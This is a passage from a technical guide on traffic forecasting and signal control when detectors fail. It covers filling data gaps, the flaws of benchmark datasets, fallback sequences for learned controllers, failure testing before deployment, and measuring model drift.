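masked mean absolute error = sum of (mask × error) ÷ sum of masks

Suppose a model predicts 50, 62 and 80 km/h, and the detector reports 54, nothing and 71. The masked mean absolute error, which leaves out the missing reading, is (4 + 9) ÷ 2 = 6.5 km/h. If the software counts the missing reading as a real 0, the error is (4 + 62 + 9) ÷ 3 = 25 km/h.

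In *Revisiting Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Missing Values*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared filling gaps before forecasting with forecasting directly from incomplete data. They deleted 20 to 70% of the readings at random from PEMS-BAY and METR-LA, a set of Los Angeles freeway speeds. Seven forecasting models then predicted the next two hours from the previous two, both with the gaps left in and after TimesNet had filled them.

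On PEMS-BAY, filling the gaps before forecasting raised the mean absolute error of six of the seven models, averaged over all missing rates. On METR-LA, it lowered the mean absolute error of six of the seven but raised the mean squared error of six, so filling seems to have reduced many small errors while making some large ones worse.

Whether filling the gaps helped also depended on the missing rate. For the model TimeXer, filling the gaps in PEMS-BAY raised the error from 0.097 to 0.146 with 20% missing, but lowered it from 0.162 to 0.134 with 70% missing. These errors are on a normalised scale, not in mph. Comparisons between missing rates need caution, because TimeXer's error after filling was lower with 60% missing (0.121) than with 20%, although losing data shouldn't make forecasting easier.

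The results from Yang, Hu and colleagues are fairly weak evidence against filling gaps. They trained TimesNet with only 10% of readings missing, then used it on data with up to 70% missing. They were also proposing their own direct method, which had the lowest average error on both datasets (0.093 and 0.262).

Other experiments support filling gaps. In *Impute On-Demand* (2026), filling gaps in PeMS data improved five-minute-ahead forecasts. *Discretizing Continuous Time Series for Imputation with Masked Diffusion Training* (2026) used energy data and a forecasting model trained on complete records. Switching to a more accurate filling method cut the forecast error by 16 to 26%. *Investigating a Model-Agnostic and Imputation-Free Approach for Irregularly-Sampled Multivariate Time-Series Modeling* (2025) found that larger filling errors generally came with larger forecast errors in weather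 data.

Differences in training explain some of the conflict between these results. If a model was trained only on complete data, gaps in its input need to be filled accurately. A model trained on data with gaps can learn to work around them, and poor estimates may then do more harm than the gaps.

In *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures*, Hamad, Mutahir and colleagues (2026) measured how well models trained on complete data perform without either kind of help. They set the readings of randomly chosen detectors to zero for the whole test period and did not retrain the models. The models predicted flow, speed and occupancy for the next hour. The table shows the mean absolute error on PEMS04, in standard deviations, averaged over the three quantities.

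| Model | Error with all detectors | Error with 10% silent | Silent share at which error passes the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2STGNN | 0.159 | 0.666 | 4% |
| Mamba4Traffic | 0.167 | 0.320 | 11% |
| DCRNN (the 2017 graph network) | 0.218 | 0.408 | 6% |
| Trafformer | 0.229 | 0.412 | 4% |

The most accurate model on complete data became the least accurate after losing a tenth of its detectors. On a second dataset, PEMS08, the models passed the limit when 9 to 16% of detectors sent no data. Nearly half the loop detectors in the Bay Area were out of service in June 2025, so all four models would far exceed the limit there unless the gaps were handled in some way.

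But zero is an especially harmful fill value. PEMS04 speeds average 63.4 mph (102 km/h) with a standard deviation of 8.25 mph (13.3 km/h), so a zero enters the model as a speed 7.7 standard deviations below average. The experiment therefore measures the damage from uncorrected zeros more than the effect of losing the information. Filling the gaps with even a historical average might give much better results, but Hamad and colleagues leave such treatments for further study. On the other hand, they chose the missing detectors at random, while real outages often cut off data from a whole stretch of road at once.

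The limit is also less strict than it sounds, because Hamad and colleagues derived it from a 10% error averaged over speed, flow and occupancy. Their figures imply that all four models exceed 10% error for occupancy even with every detector working. An agency that uses only speed or only flow should calculate its own limit.

A historical average is a useful baseline because it needs no recent data. On METR-LA, Li and colleagues measured its mean absolute error at 4.16 mph (6.7 km/h), compared with 3.60 mph (5.8 km/h) for their network one hour ahead. If missing data raise the network's error by more than 16%, the historical average becomes the better forecast. On PEMS-BAY, the errors were 2.88 mph (4.6 km/h) for the historical average and 2.07 mph (3.3 km/h) for the network, so the network's error would have to rise by more than 39%. At one hour ahead, the historical average also beat three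 standard statistical and machine-learning methods on both datasets, even with no extra data removed.

### What METR-LA and PEMS-BAY hide

Much of the published evidence on traffic forecasting comes from METR-LA and PEMS-BAY, two datasets that Li and colleagues introduced as benchmarks. *Metropolis-Scale Road Network Datasets for Fine-Grained Urban Traffic Modeling* (2025) notes that most work on graph networks for traffic uses only METR-LA, PEMS-BAY or other PeMS data.

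| | METR-LA | PEMS-BAY |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Los Angeles County freeways | Bay Area freeways |
| Period | March to June 2012 | January to June 2017 |
| Detectors | 207 | 325 |
| Five-minute values | 7,094,304 | 16,937,700 |
| Missing values | 575,302 (8.11%) | 521 (0.003%) |

The totals come from *Because Every Sensor Is Unique, so Is Every Pair* (2023). Subtracting the counts of observed values in *A Time Series is Worth Five Experts* (2024) from these totals gives the numbers of missing values. The percentages match those in *Graph Markov Network for Traffic Forecasting with Missing Data* (2019).

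Even the dates given for datasets need checking. METR-LA supposedly runs from 1 March to 30 June 2012, which is 122 days, but its 34,272 time steps cover only 119. Li and colleagues say PEMS-BAY ends on 31 May, but they also describe it as six months of data, and its length fits an end date of 30 June.

Both datasets code a missing speed as zero, and the usual error score skips every target that is exactly zero. *GAS-PFN* (2026) still scores forecasts this way. Skipping zeros makes a large difference on METR-LA, where Li and colleagues' network had an error of 3.15 mph (5.1 km/h) when forecasting 30 minutes ahead. If 8.11% of the targets were false zeros and the network predicted about 58 mph (93 km/h) for each, counting them would raise the error to about 7.6 mph (12.2 km/h). Error scores from papers that treat zeros differently therefore can't be compared.

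The zeros can also affect input scaling. The published mean speed for METR-LA is 53.72 mph, with a standard deviation of 20.26 mph. If those figures include the zeros, as seems likely, the real speeds average about 58.5 mph (94 km/h), with a standard deviation of 13 mph (21 km/h). Developers should calculate the mean and standard deviation using only the readings that arrived.

Skipping zeros is riskier for flow, because a flow of zero can be real. *STGAtt* (2025) leaves zero flows out of its scores on the grounds that they often indicate road closures or system errors. A model that predicts normal traffic on a closed road then gets no penalty. An explicit mask avoids this problem by separating missing readings from true zeros.

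The choice of detectors matters even more. Li and colleagues "select" 207 and 325 sensors but give no criterion in their description of the data. The Bay Area dataset is missing only 521 of almost 17 million values, unlike the network that Rajagopal and Varaiya studied or the one that Caltrans reports on today. Either the selection favoured reliable detectors or PeMS had already filled many of the gaps, or both. If PeMS filled the gaps, some of the "measured" speeds are estimates, and a model can score well by reproducing PeMS's filling method.

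The Bremen researchers made a similar choice, but explained it. From five years of patchy data, they took 11 weeks from seven detectors at one junction because those data were 98% complete. They then deleted readings to create 50 incomplete datasets, so they knew the true value for every gap they had made. However, detectors chosen this way may be newer, better maintained or on quieter roads than those that fail.

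Researchers still compete on these benchmarks over small differences. In 2017, Li and colleagues' network had a mean absolute error of 1.74 mph (2.8 km/h) on PEMS-BAY for forecasts 30 minutes ahead. The lowest error in the comparison by *SIMBAD* (2026) was 1.58 mph (2.5 km/h), an improvement of 0.16 mph (0.26 km/h) in nine years on data with almost no gaps. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) warns that testing almost everything on the same two or three highway networks risks tuning models to those networks.

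*LargeST* (2023) addresses some of this with five years of data from 8,600 California sensors, including details of each sensor that older datasets lack. But an agency can learn more from its own outages. It can take a week when nearly every detector worked, delete the readings that were missing in its worst week, and compare the filled values and forecasts with what the detectors recorded. This test keeps the real lengths and groupings of the gaps, but loses any link between the outages and traffic in the worst week.

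### When to fill, when to give a range and when to leave the gap

Gaps of one or two readings are best filled with the simplest method available, which is interpolation in an archive and repeating the last reading in live use. For longer gaps, neighbouring detectors or a state-space model are suitable, provided the method has passed a test on gaps of the same length. Keeping a record of the original gap and flagging every filled value allows a later user to remove the filled values.

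Filled values should never serve as the correct answers when training or scoring a forecasting model. Suppose software fills a missing peak by interpolation, as in the example above, and a model correctly predicts 38 km/h at 08:30. The forecast appears to be wrong by 55 km/h when compared with the filled value of 93 km/h, and training will push the model towards predicting no congestion.

An estimate that someone will act on should come with a range. If 90% of the estimates were within 12 km/h of the truth in a test that hid morning readings to simulate outages, an estimate of 41 km/h means 29 to 53 km/h. An operator who changes the signal plan below 60 km/h can act on that range, but it is too wide for one whose threshold is 50 km/h, because the true speed could be on either side. The range should come from outages of similar length at similar times of day, because errors from quiet nights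 would make it far too narrow. A diffusion model's ranges need the same check. If its 90% ranges contain only 70% of the hidden readings, they are too narrow.

A gap is better left unfilled if every useful neighbouring detector is also missing data, or if the data will be used to detect crashes. An estimate based on past days will show normal traffic even if a crash has happened there. The same applies when a detector has been out of service for months and nothing nearby can confirm that traffic is still the same. If a bypass has opened since the detector failed, its old readings no longer reflect the traffic on that road.

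## Keeping signal control working when detectors fail

Missing data can be left blank in an archive, but a traffic signal must always show something to every approach. When a detector fails, the signal therefore falls back on a default, which determines how much delay the failure causes and which road users are delayed.

### What an ordinary signal does with a faulty detector

A fixed-time signal repeats stored timings and needs no detectors, but an actuated signal relies on them. When a detector senses a vehicle, it sends a request for green, known as a call, to the controller, the computer in the roadside cabinet that switches the lights. The controller gives that approach a minimum green and extends it while more vehicles arrive, up to a set maximum.

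When a detector is stuck on, it calls for a green light all day, so its approach gets the maximum green in every cycle, even if the road is empty. The Federal Highway Administration's 2006 handbook put the extra delay at up to half the normal daily delay. A detector that stops registering vehicles places no call, so the controller can skip the approach entirely and leave drivers waiting at a red light indefinitely.

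Newer detector cards send a constant call when the loop's circuit breaks, which causes delay but doesn't leave anyone stuck at a red light. If a detector stops responding without sending this call, technicians usually set the controller to maximum recall, which always requests the longest green for the affected approach. The handbook estimates that maximum recall can raise delay at the junction by 50% or more. It cites no measurement, but a simple calculation gives a similar figure.

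Suppose a main road gets 40 seconds of green, a side road normally gets 15, and each change between them takes 5. The cycle lasts 65 seconds. Under maximum recall the side road gets 30 seconds, and the cycle grows to 80. A driver who arrives at a random moment meets a red light with probability red ÷ cycle and then waits half of it on average, so:

average wait = red² ÷ (2 × cycle)

The main road's red grows from 25 to 40 seconds, and its average wait from 4.8 to 10 seconds. The side road's wait falls from 19.2 to 15.6 seconds. If the main road carries 80% of the traffic, the average over all drivers rises from 7.7 to 11.1 seconds, or 45%. (The formula ignores the time that queues take to clear.)

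A technician could instead hold the side road's green at its usual 15 seconds. The average wait then stays at 7.7 seconds on a normal day, but an unusually long queue no longer gets extra green time.

Neither remedy helps if nobody knows about the fault. A loop with its sensitivity set too low may detect every car but miss motorcycles, without triggering a fault alert on the detector card. Limiting how long any approach can stay red still keeps a motorcyclist from waiting indefinitely.

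### Adaptive systems

Adaptive systems such as SCOOT, developed in Britain, and SCATS, developed in Sydney, adjust the signal timings of many junctions together. SCOOT predicts arrivals from detectors well upstream of the stop line, while SCATS measures at the stop line how fully traffic uses each green. If an upstream detector goes silent and the fault is undetected, SCOOT predicts no queue and can cut the approach's green. If a stop-line detector sticks on undetected, SCATS treats the approach as full and can give it green that it doesn't need.

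Both systems can fall back on stored timings. In SCATS, for example, a junction that loses its link to the central computer can follow a plan chosen by the time of day. The number of faulty detectors that triggers a fallback depends on the system's version and settings, so an agency should get that number from the supplier and test it.

A newer adaptive system, SURTRAC, guards mainly against underestimated queues. It compares counts from upstream detectors with counts at the stop line, according to *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022). If 12 vehicles have passed upstream and 7 have crossed the stop line, about five should be waiting, regardless of the queue estimate. SURTRAC's designers accepted overestimates because they leave some spare green time. Another study in the same review found that moderate overestimates improved adaptive control. The newer detector cards also err towards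 too many vehicles.

### The Thessaloniki study

On K. Karamanli Street in Thessaloniki, software chooses a prepared signal plan every six minutes. Petkani and colleagues measured how often imperfect data led it to choose the wrong one, using readings from eight loop detectors between 06:00 and 13:00 on 27 January 2025. Each detector should have sent a reading every 90 seconds, for a total of 2,240. About 90% arrived, and about 5% of the values were invalid.

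The software combines the eight detectors into five links and gives each link its own thresholds. The link at 25th Martiou Street, for instance, counts as quiet only if its flow is below 850 vehicles an hour and its speed is above 15 km/h. The corridor gets the off-peak plan only if all five links are quiet.

Petkani and colleagues created the reference by repairing the same data. They replaced missing and invalid speeds with probe data and estimated the flows with a neural network trained on a year of readings from the corridor. They also made three worse versions of the unrepaired data by adding random noise of 5%, 10% and 15% to flows and speeds. The table shows how the 420 minutes divide in each case.

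| Data | Right plan | Peak plan in off-peak traffic | Off-peak plan in peak traffic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As received | 371 min | 49 min | 0 min | 88% |
| 5% noise | 362 min | 42 min | 16 min | 86% |
| 10% noise | 348 min | 42 min | 30 min | 83% |
| 15% noise | 343 min | 42 min | 35 min | 82% |

The paper swaps the labels "FN" and "FP" on its two error columns. The table here follows the arrows in the column headings instead, because only that reading gives the reference the same 165 minutes of peak traffic in every row.

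Petkani and colleagues then simulated the effect of each error in a model of the corridor between 08:00 and 09:00. They cut demand by 40% to represent light traffic.

| Error | Average travel time | Average waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Off-peak plan in peak traffic | 3 min 47 s → 4 min 19 s (+14%) | 1 min 51 s → 2 min 16 s (+23%) |
| Peak plan in light traffic | 2 min → 2 min 12 s (+10%) | 36 s → 48 s (+33%) |

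They conclude that running the peak plan in light traffic does more harm than running an off-peak plan in the peak, but this is true only of the percentage increase in waiting time, not the increase in seconds. An off-peak plan in the peak adds 32 seconds to each driver's wait, compared with 12 seconds for the peak plan in light traffic. It also affects more drivers. For every 1,000 drivers in the peak there are 600 in light traffic, so the total added waiting time is about 8.9 hours in the peak and 2 hours in light traffic.

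The 14% is the effect of running the wrong plan for the whole hour, not the effect of 90% completeness or any other level of data quality. The two tables together give a rough estimate of the effect of data quality. With the data as received, the peak plan ran unnecessarily for 49 of 420 minutes. If travel time was 10% longer in those minutes, the average over the morning rose by 1.2%. With 15% noise, the same calculation gives 2.2%. Even these figures may be too high, because the software is most likely to choose wrongly when traffic is close to a threshold, where both plans probably suit the traffic almost equally well.

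The reference that the paper calls ground truth is also uncertain, because the neural network's flow estimates were wrong by an average of 46 vehicles an hour, or 30%. An error of that size could turn a true flow of 830 vehicles an hour on the 25th Martiou link into 876, which would change the "right" plan from off-peak to peak. The noise in the test was random and even, whereas a detector that undercounts by 15% all day biases every decision in the same direction. The results also come from one morning on one corridor.

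### One false reading among five links

The rule itself helps to explain why the data as received produced only unnecessary peak plans. One busy link is enough to trigger the peak plan for the whole corridor. Suppose traffic is quiet, and each of the five links independently has a 5% chance of a false reading that makes it look busy. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

At ten decisions an hour, the software would choose the peak plan unnecessarily about twice an hour. It would miss a real peak much less often. If three links are over their thresholds, it would miss the peak only if all three wrongly read below them at once, which at a 5% chance each happens about once in 8,000 decisions.

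Requiring two busy links instead of one would cut false triggers to 2.3%, but real congestion on a single link would then no longer trigger a response. Requiring the same result twice in a row would cut them to 5.1% but delay the response by six minutes, and it wouldn't help when a detector stays wrong for hours. In Thessaloniki, all the links had some invalid readings, but the 25th Martiou link had the highest concentration. Repairing the detectors on that link, or adding another, may therefore help more than changing the rule.

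The software needs a separate rule for missing readings. In many programming languages, comparing a missing number with a threshold returns "false", so a link without data would fail the test for quiet traffic and trigger the peak plan. If the software instead records the missing flow as zero and keeps the last speed, the link may pass as quiet during rush hour.

### Experiments with learned controllers

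These controllers are trained by reinforcement learning. The program receives a score after each choice of timings (a lower score for longer queues, for example) and gradually learns to favour choices that lead to high scores. The result is usually a neural network that turns the current detector readings into the next signal setting.

Reinforcement-learning signal control is still largely undeployed, according to *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025). All travel times in the experiments below come from simulations.

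In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019) simulated a junction with four lanes on each approach and demand taken from a real junction. The controller's inputs were the longest queue in each phase (a group of movements that get green together) and the time since that phase last had green. A failed sensor reported a queue of zero. At each step, a working sensor had a 1% chance of failing and a failed one had a 5% chance of recovering, so each was out of order about a sixth of the time. In another test, outages lasted ten times as long, but sensors were out of order for the same share of the time.

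Rodrigues and Azevedo trained the controllers with these failures. Some versions used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the neural network during training so it can't depend too heavily on any one input. The table shows average travel time in seconds.

| Failure | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Single lanes, short outages | 315 | 222 |
| Single lanes, long outages | 259 | 233 |
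| Whole phases, short outages | 355 | 286 |
| Whole phases, long outages | 437 | 281 |

With every sensor working, the learned controller took 202 seconds, compared with 300 for an actuated signal and 341 for fixed timings. With dropout, the learned controller beat an actuated signal that had perfect detectors, but without it, the controller did worse than fixed timings when whole phases lost their data. The comparison with the actuated signal somewhat favors the learned controller, because the actuated signal ran on the simulator's default settings.

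Losing data from a single lane did less damage because the controller used only the longest queue in each phase. If two lanes hold eight and six vehicles and the first lane's sensor fails, the input falls from eight to six instead of to zero.

Mei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Traffic Signal Control under Missing Data*, hid all data from up to a quarter of the junctions in three simulated networks, which resembles the failure of a whole cabinet. They estimated the traffic at each hidden junction by averaging readings from neighbouring junctions a moment earlier.

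One method they tried at hidden junctions was max-pressure control, a simple rule that gives green to the movement with the largest difference between the queue waiting to enter the junction and the queue on the road beyond it. The table shows average travel time in seconds with 25% of junctions hidden.

| Control | Hangzhou | New York | Synthetic grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timings everywhere | 609 | 1,100 | 714 |
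| Learned, with fixed timings at hidden junctions | 396 | 1,013 | 574 |
| Learned, with max-pressure on estimates at hidden junctions | 383 | 1,219 | 720 |
| One learned controller shared by all junctions, using estimates where needed | 331 | 317 | 540 |

Control based on estimates can be better or worse than fixed timings, depending on how the controller uses the estimates. The shared controller did best in all three networks. Max-pressure with estimates did worse than using fixed timings at every junction in two of the networks. Training a separate controller for each junction did worse than those fixed timings in all three, because the controllers at hidden junctions trained only on estimates. Most methods also did worse when two hidden junctions were next to each other, probably because neither could supply the other with data.

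*Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control* (Shi, Devailly and colleagues, 2023) trained controllers on small artificial road networks with complete data, then tested them on models of Manhattan and part of Luxembourg. To simulate missing data, the tests replaced the speed and position of 20%, 40% or 60% of vehicles with zeros. The controllers still received each vehicle's lane, so the test resembles gaps in probe-vehicle data more than failed loop detectors.

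In Luxembourg, the average travel time with fixed timings was 621 seconds. Two earlier learned controllers did better than this with 20% of the data missing (534 and 527 seconds), but worse with 60% missing (722 and 683 seconds). The new controller, RGLight, which combines two separately trained networks, averaged 573 seconds with 60% missing. In Manhattan, all three learned controllers beat fixed timings even with 60% missing, mainly because fixed timings performed so badly there, averaging 1,872 seconds.

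Many recent comparisons still assume perfect sensors. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (March 2026) reports 11 to 31% less delay with reinforcement learning than with a well-tuned actuated signal at one simulated junction, but leaves sensor failure to future work.

*Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader test, covering 18 methods for helping learned controllers cope with differences between simulator and street. The researchers tried them on ten networks modelled on five real places, using a second simulated environment in place of the street. In the tests of sensor failure, each lane's detector had a 5%, 20%, 50% or 70% chance of being out of action for the whole run. In some cases, even the best method gave longer travel times than doing nothing about the failures.

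Al Rafi and colleagues found that, across all the problems they tested, the most effective methods generally estimate what has changed, such as the true number of vehicles when a sensor reading is noisy. Training a controller to be insensitive to such changes generally worked less well. This supports repairing the input and leaving the controller unchanged, as *MDRC* does. In simulations based on real cities, *MDRC*'s approach cut average travel time by 12.75% when sensors were missing.

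In another of the paper's comparisons, a simpler method did best. With uniform random noise in the readings from a network in Jinan, a learned controller took 483 seconds, compared with 428 for fixed timings. Reconstruction reduced the learned controller's time to 327 seconds, but max-pressure control took 313 seconds with the same noise and no reconstruction.

Max-pressure is itself vulnerable to detectors that miss vehicles. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) found that a version based on queues alone did markedly worse as the share of missed vehicles rose, while a version that also used connected-vehicle data was much less sensitive. Within the range tested, the share of vehicles missed on each affected lane mattered more than the number of lanes affected. A few detectors that undercount badly may therefore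 do more harm than many that undercount slightly.

*MDRC* also includes two tests with real equipment. The first used an hour of readings from 12 detector channels at a real junction. With half the channels disabled, the software recovered much of the missing pattern from the others. The second connected roadside radars, a server and a commercial signal controller for 9.16 hours. The system produced a decision in 99.79% of its one-second cycles and never recommended a setting outside the signal plan. These tests show that the system can run fast enough for live use, but they don't measure whether drivers wait less when sensors fail. In the second test, 69 cycles passed without a decision, so the signal also needs a fallback for software failures.

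The experiments of Rodrigues and Azevedo and of Shi and colleagues are limited because they replace lost data with zeros. A modern detector card with a broken loop instead reports that a vehicle is always present, so a controller trained only on false zeros is not exposed in training to a detector that is stuck on.

### A fallback sequence

A fallback is the simpler control that takes over when the data or the model can't be trusted. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2024 design by Jiang and others that switches from a learned controller to a repeating cycle when its observations are poor. An agency can add intermediate steps so that the junction can still partly respond to traffic when one loop detector fails.

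| Level | Basis for the timings | Enter when | Move back up when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Normal | Live readings | – | – |
| 2. Neighbour estimates | Working detectors nearby | A detector fails a check for 5 minutes and the necessary neighbours work | It passes every check for 30 minutes and agrees with the estimate to within 15% |
| 3. Historical profile | Usual flow for that weekday and time | The neighbours fail too, or a known crash or closure makes the estimates unreliable | The neighbours pass every check for 30 minutes and the road is clear |
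| 4. Fixed timings | A stored plan for the time of day | Too many detectors fail, the profile is out of date, or the software misses three decisions in a row | The cause has gone and all checks pass for an hour |

These numbers are starting points, and each agency should adjust them after its own failure test. The conditions for moving back up are stricter than those for moving down because many detectors recover and then fail again. If a detector alternated between working and failing every ten minutes, control would switch six times an hour under a single threshold, and each switch can disturb the coordination between junctions. If a repaired detector's readings still differ from the estimate, a technician should count vehicles at the site before anyone decides which is wrong.

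Green time based on the average flow in a historical profile is too short in many cycles. Suppose a side road usually carries 300 vehicles an hour at this time, or an average of 5.4 per 65-second cycle. If the first vehicle needs two seconds to start moving and each vehicle takes two seconds to cross, 5.4 vehicles need about 13 seconds. But if vehicles arrive at random, more than five will arrive in nearly half of all cycles, too many for a 13-second green. A green of 18 seconds serves eight vehicles, which is enough in about 90% of cycles.

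Signals should switch from a learned controller to fixed timings at the level of missing data where fixed timings start to perform better. In the Luxembourg simulation, linear interpolation between the published results puts that level at about 35% for one of the earlier learned controllers and 46% for the other. In Manhattan, neither controller reached that point, so a limit based on the Manhattan results would keep a controller running in Luxembourg after fixed timings had become the better option.

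The limit also depends on the quality of the stored plan. Mei and colleagues tuned their fixed timings to each network before comparing them with anything else. A plan that nobody has revised for ten years could do much worse, so the agency should update its fallback plans when traffic changes, even if they rarely run.

The roadside controller, not the learned software, should always enforce minimum greens, the yellow and all-red intervals between phases, and the longest permitted red. Then a detector that stops reporting can't leave a driver stuck at a red light, whatever the software recommends.

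### A failure test before deployment

The test compares the new controller with the existing one and with fixed timings, using the same simulated traffic and faults. Rodrigues and Azevedo instead gave the existing signal perfect detectors. That is a demanding benchmark, but it doesn't show which system would do better if the same loop detector failed for both.

1. Run all three controllers without faults, to have something to compare against.
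2. Inject one fault at a time: a silent detector, a detector stuck on, one that misses 20% of vehicles, one that fails and recovers every ten minutes, and readings that arrive two minutes late.
3. Inject grouped faults: all the detectors at one junction, then all those on a shared communication line.
4. Repeat each fault in light traffic, in the peak and after a crash that blocks a lane, with at least ten different sets of random arrivals.
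5. Raise the share of failed detectors in steps to 100%, to find any sudden jump in travel time.

Steps 2 to 4 take 7 × 3 × 10 = 210 runs for each controller, which a computer can finish unattended.

The simulation should include the agency's own fault-detection software, with its real delays and mistakes. If the test sends the controller an immediate list of failed detectors, it measures only how well the fallback works once it starts. The results should include the longest wait on each approach as well as the average. If 20 of 1,000 drivers wait an extra five minutes at a side road with a dead detector, the average rises by only six seconds.

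The agency should set the pass conditions before it sees the results. Reasonable conditions are that no fault makes average travel time longer than under fixed timings, no approach waits at red longer than the permitted maximum, and the control system reaches the right fallback level within the planned time. After the simulated repair, the system should return to normal without switching back and forth. The same test should be part of the checks before any updated model is released.

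A simulator can't show whether the real cabinet behaves as its manual describes. Before the controller goes live, technicians should connect it to the same model of cabinet in a workshop, unplug detector cards, cut the communication line and switch off the server. On the street, the new software can first run without controlling the lights, while the agency records what it would have done each time a real detector fails. Finally, the agency should disconnect one detector at a quiet hour, with a technician beside the cabinet, and check that the signal still serves every approach and that the alarm reaches someone who can repair the fault.

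## Measuring how quickly a model loses accuracy as traffic changes

A forecasting model can lose accuracy while every detector works, because traffic stops following the patterns in its training data. An agency can measure the loss by leaving a model unchanged and scoring it on data from later months. In published tests a year after training, some models' errors had more than doubled, while others' had barely changed or had fallen. The difference depended mostly on the model's design.

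### Four forms of change

Concept drift is a kind of distribution shift in which the relation between a model's inputs and the quantity being predicted changes over time. Suppose a two-lane road carries 3,000 vehicles an hour at 95 km/h. In the school holidays its flow falls to 2,400, but speed still depends on flow in the same way, so the inputs have shifted without concept drift. If road works then close one lane, the same 2,400 vehicles an hour form a queue, but a model fitted before the works will still forecast free-flowing traffic.

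| Form | Example | Error of an unchanged model |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | A lane closure | Jumps on the first day and stays high until the lane reopens |
| Gradual | Population growth | Creeps up; at 2% a year, traffic is 10% higher after five years |
| Recurring | School holidays | Rises in the same weeks each year, unless the training data include earlier holidays |
| Temporary | A one-day event, such as a football match | Rises for a few hours, then returns to normal |

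A one-day disruption such as a football match barely changes a monthly accuracy score. If the error triples on one day out of 30, the month's average error rises by less than 7%.

Chen and Liang (2025), in *Learning with Calibration*, distinguish changes in the size of a peak from changes in its timing. If the peak moves from 8:00 to 7:30, a model that still places it at 8:00 forecasts too little traffic at 7:30 and too much at 8:00. They also list ageing sensors among the causes of shift. Sensor drift, a gradual change in how an instrument responds, can raise a model's error just as changing traffic does, so an agency should rule it out before attributing the error to changing traffic.

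### The frozen-model test

1. Save the model's parameters, its input scaling and its list of detectors, and record the last day of its training data.
2. Score this frozen model on each later month, using only readings that arrived and passed screening. Leave out detectors that crews recalibrated in the meantime, or correct their readings.
3. For each of those months, train a fresh model of the same design on an equal amount of more recent data, ending before the month begins. Score it on the same readings.
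4. Score a seasonal average as well, such as each detector's mean for that weekday and time in the same season of earlier years.
5. Split every score by road and by hour.

The loss from ageing is then:

loss = frozen model's error ÷ fresh model's error − 1

The table gives an invented example for a model whose training data end in December. Errors are in vehicles per five minutes.

| Month | Frozen model | Fresh model | Seasonal average | Loss |
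|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20.0 | 20.0 | 27.0 | 0% |
| July | 17.0 | 16.5 | 24.0 | 3% |
| Next January | 24.0 | 20.4 | 29.0 | 18% |

The frozen model's error falls by 15% between January and July, but only because summer traffic is easier to forecast. By the next January, the model has lost 18% of its accuracy. It still forecasts better than the seasonal average, so switching it off would make forecasts worse.

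The seasonal average also shows whether some roads are harder to forecast. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM, two forecasting models that need no training on local data. On one group of 37 Los Angeles detectors, Chronos-2's errors were 19% higher than on the other detectors, and TimesFM's were 21% higher. A historical average lost even more accuracy on that group, so the increase doesn't show that the models had failed.

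Light traffic can make a model look more or less accurate, depending on how error is measured. In San Diego, Chronos-2's error was 34% lower outside peak hours than during them when measured in vehicles, but 63% higher when measured as a percentage of traffic flow, so an agency should report both measures.

Splitting error measurements by hour helps to find errors at the start and end of congestion, but splitting them by traffic state finds these errors more directly. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, split them by traffic state for congestion-prone detectors in the Bay Area. For forecasts an hour ahead, the average error was about 3 mph (5 km/h) overall, but about 11 mph (18 km/h) when traffic was between free flow and congestion. A model could therefore become much worse at forecasting the start of a queue while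 its overall score barely changed.

A loss of accuracy measured over only a few days should be reported with an uncertainty range. A month has only eight to ten weekend days, and the five-minute errors within a day tend to rise and fall together, so Bishi and colleagues calculated their ranges by resampling whole days. Chronos-2's error in San Diego was 29% higher on weekends than on weekdays, with a 95% range of 13% to 45%. TimesFM's error was 8% higher, but its range was −2% to 20%, so the increase could be due to chance.

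### Why ordinary tests miss the loss

A random split puts readings from every month into both the training and the test data. If a bypass opens in June, the model trains on days from before and after the opening, so the test doesn't measure how accurate it would have been in the first week. Neighbouring samples also overlap. The hour of input starting at 8:00 shares 11 of its 12 five-minute readings with the hour starting at 8:05, so a model can score well by predicting nearly the same values it saw in a training sample.

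Testing on a period soon after training avoids the overlap but leaves little time for traffic to change. With the usual split of 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing, the METR-LA test starts 12 days after training ends and lasts 24 days. On PEMS-BAY, the gap is 18 days and the test lasts 36 days. Neither test can measure the effect of a different season or a year of traffic growth.

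A model that performs poorly in one test period can be the most accurate in another. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Spatiotemporal Model in Urban Scenario*, trained 13 models on flows from 170 detectors in Riverside and San Bernardino counties between 1 July and 18 August 2016. They tested each model on the rest of that August and on the same dates a year later. STAEformer, an attention network, had the lowest error in 2016, but its error more than doubled in 2017. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a plain neural network, was among the three worst models in 2016 and the best in 2017.

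### Losses after one year and after many

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Inflexibility of Adaptive Embedding in Traffic Forecasting*, retested models on four California datasets in the same months a year later. Yin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From XXLTraffic to EvoXXLTraffic*, followed nine California districts for up to 27 years and compared a small graph network frozen after its first year with the same design retrained every year. The table gives mean absolute errors, in vehicles per five minutes, from these two studies and the 2016 test.

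| Data and time span | Frozen model | Its error | Compared with | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside and San Bernardino, 2016 to 2017 | STAEformer | 31.4 | 13.5 in 2016 | 132% |
| Same | Graph WaveNet | 25.4 | 14.7 in 2016 | 73% |
| Same | LSTM (recurrent network) | 16.8 | 16.5 in 2016 | 2% |
| Same | MLP | 16.2 | 16.1 in 2016 | 1% |
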